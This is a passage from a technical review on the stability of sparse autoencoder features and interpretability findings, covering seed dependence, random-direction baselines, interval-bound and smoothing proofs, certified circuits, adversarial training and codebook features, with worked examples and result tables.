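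Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds, because Paulo and Belrose note that absorption gets worse with longer training while the overlap between seeds improves. They attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many different local optima.

### More data, similar scores, different latents

Ghosh and colleagues varied the data instead of the seed. They compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations, using the same pairing method and the same cutoff of 0.7:

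| Activations used | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The "same partner" columns require only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, even if the resemblance is weak. In one such pair, the latent from the smaller run fired on medical words, especially those about cancer, while its partner in the reference fired on mathematical expressions and code.

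Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million activations, when only 17% of the BatchTopK latents were shared. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has settled on its final latents. Even the sharing figures may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

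Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, a dictionary trained on a fixed share of the activations will match one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that only one set of feature directions is optimal, apart from the order of the latents, and that training finds it. The differences between seeds suggest that at least one of these assumptions does not hold in practice.

### Different axes for the same space

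Two dictionaries can represent the same information but differ in which latents are active. Suppose an activation's component in some plane is (3, 1). One dictionary has latents along the two axes, which score 3 and 1. Another has latents along axes rotated by 45 degrees, which score 2.8 and −1.4. With a threshold of 0.5, both latents are active in the first dictionary but only one is active in the second.

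Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, propose that many seed-dependent latents arise in this way. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread through the space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The first group reappeared almost perfectly with every seed, while a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The location of the plane was much more consistent across dictionaries than the individual latents within it.

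This would explain how individual latents can change while the network's representation has a stable structure. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on a particular latent, because the dictionaries failed to reliably recover the 20 definite features that the artificial data had in that plane.

Flovik's work on an image classifier shows that interventions can be more consistent than the latents behind them. In *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), ten autoencoders with different seeds learned distinct sets of latents from the last internal layer of a ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into ten classes. For each autoencoder, Flovik took the latent most strongly associated with a class and weakened the classifier's final weights in proportion to that latent's direction:

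new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the latent's contribution to the number that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength of the edit. As α increased, the class's accuracy followed nearly the same curve for all ten autoencoders, and the same classes were hardest to suppress. Retraining the classifier changed which classes were hardest to suppress, so this seems to depend mainly on the network.

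Agreement may be easier to achieve here than in a language model because there were only ten classes, the edit acted immediately before the output, and Flovik chose the latent that dominated each class. The test measured the effect of an edit, not whether the latents switch on and off for the same images.

### The same network, four dictionaries

The neutrino study allows a clearer comparison because Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four dictionaries with different seeds on the same frozen network. Each dictionary's reconstruction explained about 99.4% of the variation in the network's activations.

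They looked for one latent that detects bright events with little noise and another that detects events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector did not fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise. Each candidate also had to distinguish its target events from others with similar brightness, numbers of pulses and direction, to rule out latents that only tracked one of those properties.

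| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events: AUROC | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| Passed every control | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Auxiliary events: AUROC | 0.840 | 0.748 | no candidate | 0.753 |
| Passed every control | yes | no | – | no |

The missing latent for seed 3 can't reflect a change in the network, because the network was the same each time. The network also contained the information, since principal component analysis, which uses no dictionary, found a direction that detected auxiliary events with an AUROC of 0.847. Every dictionary had over 100 latents whose average value rose with the share of auxiliary pulses. Seed 3 had spread the property over many weak latents instead of concentrating it in one.

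Seed 1 was the team's reference dictionary. Had they trained only that one, they would have reported two detectors of apparently similar standing.

### Is there a correct list of features?

Retraining at a different size also changes the list of latents. A larger dictionary can replace one latent with several more specific ones, so a "bad weather" latent might become separate latents for storms, fog and snow. Leask and colleagues concluded that latents are not canonical units (the single complete set of indivisible features that a network uses). As Paulo and Belrose recount, a second autoencoder trained on the latents of the first, called a meta-SAE, can break them down into further features.

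An on/off reading then depends on the dictionary's level of detail as well as on the network. The reading can still be reliable, since a latent for bad weather and a latent for storms can both be accurate. But the absence of a "bad weather" latent from the larger dictionary would not be evidence about whether the network represents bad weather. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activation space, not as an inventory of what the model uses.

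### Comparison with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on standard tests are a poor guide to choosing the right dictionary when several describe the same network differently.

The first test used artificial activations, each made of 100 numbers and built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variation. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%.

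These data were very crowded. Interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 by the formula √(k/d), compared with 0.125 in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions. But crowding alone can't explain the failures, because when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, while keeping part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The most successful version, called "soft-frozen", required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It scored 0.87 for interpretability (against 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries), 0.69 for detecting labelled concepts with a single latent (against 0.72), and 0.73 for targeted edits of facts (against 0.72).

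The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal about the features, and its encoder is free to learn as well. Each decoder direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature originally at right angles to it. By comparison, among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine below 0.1.

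The version with a frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for on/off readings, because the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. This version learned only its thresholds and decoder, and it did clearly worse. About 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its score for targeted edits was 0.63. Even so, it detected labelled concepts with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the ordinary dictionary at the same sparsity and 50% for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

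Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. A dictionary that clearly outperformed the random versions would be better supported. Until one does, a high interpretability score is not enough to show that a flipped latent reflects an event inside the network.

### Following a feature through the layers

A feature that the network relies on should often persist for several layers. If a latent flips at layer 10 but the feature is intact at layer 15, the flip may have made little difference. This comparison requires a rule for when latents at different layers represent the same feature.

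Balagansky and colleagues also used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents from separate dictionaries at neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, treating two latents as the same feature if their directions were similar. But Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the public Gemma collection started from the same seed. Latents at the same position in two dictionaries therefore started with the same direction, and some matches may result from that shared start. This is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay close to their starting values during training. Dictionaries with different seeds at each layer would give a fairer test.

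Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer autoencoder avoids the pairing problem by training one dictionary on the activations of many layers, so that a feature is the same latent whichever layer it fires on. Because the encoder weights don't change between layers, the autoencoder can stop detecting a feature that the network rewrites along a new direction, as may happen when one layer cancels another's output.

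A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each latent separate encoder and decoder directions for every layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. But in the basic design, each latent has one value, computed from all the layers together. If a disturbance removes the feature at layer 10 and later layers restore it, an experimenter can't tell from this value where the change occurred without first separating the layers' contributions.

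Sometimes there is no matching latent. In PolarBERT, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a latent that detected an event's depth in the ice with an AUROC of 0.986 at layer 2, and another with 0.925 at layer 3. At layer 8, the best latent reached only 0.598. If someone disturbed layer 2 and found no active depth latent at layer 8, they couldn't attribute its absence to the disturbance, because the undisturbed network has no such latent there either.

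### A test that combines the methods

Suppose that latent A at layer 10 matches latent B at layer 15, and that both fire reliably on labelled examples of a concept. An experimenter could train probes for the same concept at both layers, disturb the activation at layer 10 until A switches off, run the remaining layers and take all four readings:

| Latent A | Probe at layer 10 | Latent B | Probe at layer 15 | Likely explanation |
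|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | on | on | only A's reading changed |
| off | on | off | on | the feature survived, but both latents missed it |
| off | off | on | on | later layers restored the feature |
| off | off | off | off | the network's representation changed and did not recover |

The scores would be more informative than the on/off readings. If the layers between A and B don't respond to the disturbance, and B has the same encoder weights as A, both scores fall by the same amount. If the disturbance lowers A's score by 2 and B's by 0.5, those layers have removed three quarters of its effect on the score. If B's score falls by 4 instead, they have doubled the effect.

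The result also depends on the choice of disturbance. A push directly against A's encoder weights exploits whatever is peculiar to that dictionary and may hardly affect the probe, while a push against the probe's weights targets the concept as the labels define it. Using both, with dictionaries from several seeds, would show whether A's flips track changes in the concept or only changes along A's encoder weights.

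## Proving and improving stability

The experiments described so far can show that a disturbance flips a detection. But even if a detection survives every disturbance an experimenter tries, another may still flip it. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers all disturbances up to a given size.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

In 4,096 dimensions, a detector with a margin of 1 flips under a push of length 2 directly against its weights, but a million random pushes of that length would almost certainly all fail to flip it. Searches that follow the gradient are much better at finding the right direction, but they can also miss it.

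*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports an extreme case, a language model trained against a one-step attack on its token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). The model would have seemed robust if tested only with that attack, under which its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 1.20. Under a ten-step attack, its loss was 24.70, far worse than the 10.8 that would result from guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

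For a linear detector that reads the disturbed numbers directly, the margin is already a proof. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, give a version for disturbances that may move every number by up to ε. The score can then fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the detection is safe as long as

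ε < (w · x − t) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

They argue that detectors should therefore use few inputs. If w has length 1, the divisor is 1 when all the weight is on one input and 64 when it is spread evenly over 4,096. This advantage disappears if we limit the total length of the disturbance, because the divisor is then the length of w, which is 1 in both cases. For nonlinear classifiers, Steunou and colleagues give only a general limit on how fast the output can change.

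### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bounds are the simplest way to extend such a proof through several layers. We start with the range of values that each input can take, calculate the range for each node in the next layer, and continue to the output. If the lowest possible final score is above the threshold, no input within those ranges can flip the detection.

For example, take a network with two inputs and two nodes:

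h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The detection is on if h₁ − h₂ is positive. For the inputs (1.0, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 0.2, so the score is 0.6. If each input can move by 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible h₁ is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the largest possible h₂ is 1.1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.4, so the score can't be lower than 0.2. The table adds the result for movements of 0.2:

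| Each input moves by up to | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Bound on the score | True range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The bound in the first row proves that the detection stays on. The bound in the second row is too loose to prove this, because it includes negative scores even though the true minimum is 0.2.

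The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no input produces both. The first requires x₁ = 0.8 and the second requires x₁ = 1.2. When both nodes are on, x₁ cancels and the score is 1 − 2x₂, so the detection can't flip until x₂ reaches 0.5, a movement of 0.3. Interval bounds can prove the detection safe only for movements below 0.15, half the true limit.

The same error occurs at every layer, because each new set of ranges forgets how the nodes depend on one another. Suppose that a layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees:

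(x, y) → ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

Suppose also that added constants keep every ReLU on, so each layer only rotates its input by 45 degrees. Eight layers make a full turn, so the true ranges at the end are the same as at the start. But the interval calculation widens both ranges by a factor of √2 at each layer, which makes them 16 times too wide after eight layers and about a million times too wide after 40. This kind of proof can therefore fail by a wide margin on a deep network that is perfectly stable.

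Tighter methods keep track of some of the dependence. For movements of 0.2, the input to h₂'s ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.6. Over that range, h₂ is never above the straight line 0.75 × (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8). Since h₁ stays on, the score is at least

x₁ − x₂ − 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) = 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.6

The smallest value of this expression is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, which is enough to prove the detection, as interval bounds could not. We can find the exact minimum, 0.2, by treating h₂ on and h₂ off as separate cases. But each additional node that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 40 of them can produce about a trillion.

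### Proving that a circuit matches its network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies proofs of this kind to circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons or image filters, that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually fix all other components at constant values and check whether the output stays close to the full network's output. They can check only a limited number of inputs, and a small change to one of those inputs might make the two outputs differ.

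Hadad and colleagues' definition covers a continuous region instead. They draw a ball of a chosen radius around each of several inputs. A circuit is input-robust if, for every point z in these balls,

|circuit's output at z − full network's output at z| ≤ δ

where δ is a chosen tolerance. To prove this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and treat the pair as one larger network. They then ask α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. A second guarantee lets the components outside the circuit vary, too, over all the values that they could take for inputs in a region.

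To find circuits, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit passes the test. They compare circuits that had to pass a proof with circuits that only had to match the network on sampled inputs:

| Images | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average time for a proved circuit |
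|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, and they have only 1 to 3 more components on average. Each sampling run took less than a second, so a more thorough search for disagreements would probably have rejected some of the fragile circuits too, but it couldn't have proved the rest robust.

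These networks are very small: based on the layer sizes listed in the paper, the traffic-sign network has about 270,000 weights, whereas GPT-2 small has 124 million. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs still have limited ability to handle state-of-the-art models.

The definition also concerns whether the two outputs agree, not whether either is stable. If a small change to an image makes both the full network and the circuit mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the circuit still counts as input-robust.

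### A guarantee against edits to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of instability. To find a circuit for crocodiles, researchers run a discovery algorithm on a set of crocodile photographs. If they replace a few photographs with equally good ones, the algorithm may return a different circuit, even though the network has not changed.

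Their remedy is a form of randomised smoothing, which replaces a single decision with a vote over many randomly altered versions of the data. They delete each photograph with probability p, run the discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeat 1,000 times. A component is "certified in" if it belongs to the circuit in more than a share τ of the runs, and "certified out" if it is absent in more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

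We can derive the guarantee by counting the runs that an edit can affect. An edit here means adding, removing or replacing one photograph, and it matters only in runs that keep the photograph concerned. After r edits, a run omits all the affected photographs with probability pʳ, and the algorithm then receives the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as

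pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so pʳ must be at least 0.55, which holds for one edit but not for two. Protection against five edits would require deleting about 89% of the photographs in every run, which leaves the algorithm few photographs unless the set is large. Because the votes come from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

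The argument above proves that one edit can't move a certified component from "in" to "out". The edit could still make the method abstain, for example by lowering the component's share of the vote from 95.1% to 94.9%. Anani and colleagues claim slightly more than this, stating that the decision about a certified component will not change.

This method works on much larger networks because it treats the discovery algorithm as a black box. Anani and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and to GPT-2 small. On three language tasks, with prompts like those used for discovery, the certified circuits performed as well as ordinary ones while using 38% to 75% fewer connections.

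The image results look even better but are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 classifier was right 7% of the time, while certified circuits for individual classes were right 94% of the time. But each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. Some of the improvement may come from a bias towards one answer.

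### A single feature in a large language model

Neither guarantee covers whether a given latent in a large language model stays on when someone rewords the prompt or adds noise to an activation. Hadad and colleagues' proofs cover changes to the input, but they compare outputs and so far exist only for small image networks. Anani and colleagues' guarantee extends to a language model, but it covers changes to the researcher's dataset, not disturbances to the network's activations.

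The problem of verifying a latent would be simple to formulate. An encoder score is another weighted sum, so a verification program could treat the latent as an output and check whether its score can fall below the threshold. One obstacle is the size of the model. Another is that most vectors in a ball around a token's embedding correspond to no token, while a paraphrase can change many tokens at once and fall far outside the ball.

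Smoothing might get further, since it only requires running the model many times. An experimenter could add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an early activation and record how often a latent at a later layer is on. If the latent is on in a share q of noisy runs, a standard smoothing theorem guarantees that it will stay on in most noisy runs after any further disturbance shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used earlier for paraphrases.

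For q = 0.999, this length is about 3.1σ. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 64σ long, so the latent would have to withstand random noise about 20 times as long as the largest disturbance the theorem covers. Establishing this q with 99.9% confidence would take about 7,000 runs with no failures. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the majority vote, not to the latent's reading in one ordinary run.

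### How training against attacks might purify features

Developers can try to train a more stable network instead of proving that an existing one is stable. Adversarial training does this by searching for damaging perturbations during training and teaching the network to give the right answer despite them. Huang and colleagues' rank stabilisation, by contrast, changes only the dictionary.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a theory of how this works. They assume that each input is a sum of a few features, chosen from a large set of perpendicular directions, plus noise. Each feature can be positive or negative, and the correct answer is the sign of their weighted sum. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data produces neurons that predict well but also contain small amounts of very many features, which they call dense mixtures.

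Suppose an input contains 25 of 10,000 possible features, each with a strength of 0.2 or −0.2. A neuron has weight 1 on its main feature and 0.005 on each of the others. On an ordinary input, the contributions of the other features mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.005. An attacker can instead add 0.002 to all 10,000 features, so that their effects on the neuron add up. This perturbation is only a fifth as long as the input, but it changes the neuron's score by about 0.1, or 20 times the other features' usual contribution.

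Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and keeps the main part of each neuron. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, a normally trained network has almost no accuracy under small attacks, no matter how much data it was trained on. After adversarial training with a simple attack, its accuracy is nearly perfect against every perturbation of the same size.

The network also needs its thresholds to resist these attacks. In the example, a linear classifier that adds up the 10,000 features would typically score about 1 or −1, and the attacker's tiny changes could shift that score by 20. A network that first sets any feature with a strength below 0.1 to zero ignores all of these changes and keeps the 25 real features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers and other simple models can't resist such attacks on their data, even when they classify ordinary inputs well.

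In this theory, the vulnerability comes from the way gradient descent builds up the neurons' weights. Interference in superposition can't be the cause, because the features are perpendicular. A real network could have both problems, so greater robustness after adversarial training is not by itself evidence that superposition has decreased.

The proof covers only two-layer networks and this artificial kind of data. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with deeper image classifiers fit the same pattern. Adversarial training raised one ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from over 80% to over 65%.

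### Adversarial training in a language model

Elimadi tested what adversarial training does to the features of a language model. Elimadi trained seven copies of GPT-2 small on the same additional billion tokens, in the same order. One copy trained normally, while the other six also trained against a ten-step attack on the token embeddings, with three attack sizes and two weightings of the attacked text.

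The attack raised the loss of the normal copy by 1.64 and that of the most robust copy by 0.36. Both remained over 99% accurate at indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The robust copy did worse at a second task, Greater-Than, which means completing a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a plausible final year. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the normal copy.

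Elimadi then trained three sparse autoencoders with different seeds for each copy. All had 12,288 latents, with an average of 32 active per token. The first count for each task covers every latent that was active at a relevant position in any of the prompts. The second covers the latents that together account for 90% of the estimated contributions to the answer:

| Task and count | Normal copy, three seeds | Robust copy, three seeds |
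|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, active latents | 1,612 / 1,634 / 1,556 | 1,196 / 1,188 / 1,162 |
| Indirect object, 90% of contributions | 343 / 363 / 341 | 276 / 280 / 262 |
| Greater-Than, active latents | 563 / 561 / 533 | 360 / 385 / 357 |
| Greater-Than, 90% of contributions | 90 / 78 / 85 | 63 / 61 / 59 |

The robust copy used fewer latents in every comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a favorable random seed. Elimadi notes that the Greater-Than counts are weaker evidence, because a model that is worse at a task may use fewer features for it. The autoencoders also reconstructed the robust copy's activations slightly better, with 2.7% lower error.

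The first count includes every latent that fires on at least one prompt. Since the prompts for each task follow a few templates, the lower count could mean that fewer latents switch on and off as the names and years change. It could also mean that the robust copy represents fewer features. Elimadi didn't test whether individual latents flip less often under paraphrase or attack, which would help distinguish these explanations.

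The study's main question was whether fewer active latents go with smaller circuits. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components by their estimated importance for the indirect object task. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that it recovers when all the other connections carry values from a prompt with the names swapped. The table shows how many connections each copy needed, on a coarse grid of sizes:

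| Faithfulness | Normal copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A simpler set of latents therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller circuit. The robust copy's circuit was larger at 70%, equal at 80% and 85%, and much smaller at 90% and 95%. The fourfold gap at 90% partly reflects the choice of threshold, since with 1,000 connections the normal copy was just below it at 87% and the robust copy just above it at 91%. The difference at 95% is more reliable, since with 8,000 connections the normal copy was at 91% and the robust copy at 98%. The same advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in the other robust copies and in another pair trained on different text.

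### Networks with discrete bottlenecks

A more drastic approach is to make the internal states discrete, so that small disturbances can disappear completely. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) add a codebook, a learned set of vectors called codes, to the components of a transformer. The codebook compares a component's output with every code by cosine similarity, picks the *k* most similar codes and passes on their sum instead of the original output. The researchers then train the whole model further to work with this restriction.

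The codebook determines what later layers receive from a component, whereas a sparse autoencoder is normally used to analyze a network's activations without changing them. A disturbance that leaves the choice of codes unchanged therefore has no effect on the component's contribution. However, Tamkin and colleagues place the codebooks before the components' outputs join the residual stream, so noise added directly to the stream can still bypass them and reach later layers.

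The cost depends on how tight the restriction is. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, the accuracy of next-token predictions was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No codebooks | 50.5% |
| Codebooks on attention, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on attention, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on MLPs, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| Codebooks on MLPs, 16 groups with k = 64 each | 48.5% |
| Ordinary model with 160 million parameters | 46.8% |

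The larger model with eight codes per attention head performs about as well as an ordinary one less than half its size. The loss can be greater on tasks that need exact internal states. In an artificial task, a small transformer had to follow the rules for moving between 100 numbered states. It made valid moves 97% of the time without codebooks, 64% with a single code per codebook in both attention and MLPs, and 96% with 128 codes per codebook.

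In the artificial task, codes for particular states were right 97% of the time when they fired, compared with 71% for the best neurons at the same sensitivity. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Codes have less clear-cut meanings in ordinary text. For example, a code for fighting and violence in a model of children's stories might fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

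The choice of code still has a margin, because it depends on continuous similarities. The formula for two competing latents under TopK applies here, with the encoder weights replaced by the codes rescaled to length 1. Suppose a component's output has length 10, its cosine similarities to the chosen code and the closest rival are 0.62 and 0.60, and the two codes have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The margin is then 0.2, or 2% of the output's length. If *k* is 1 and both codes have length 6, a disturbance just over 0.2 changes what the component passes on by 6, about 30 times as much.

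With a larger *k*, a single swap changes a smaller part of the sum, but more codes near the cutoff could swap. Codebooks remove disturbances within the margin and magnify those that cross it, so their stability depends on how often ordinary rewording changes the codes.
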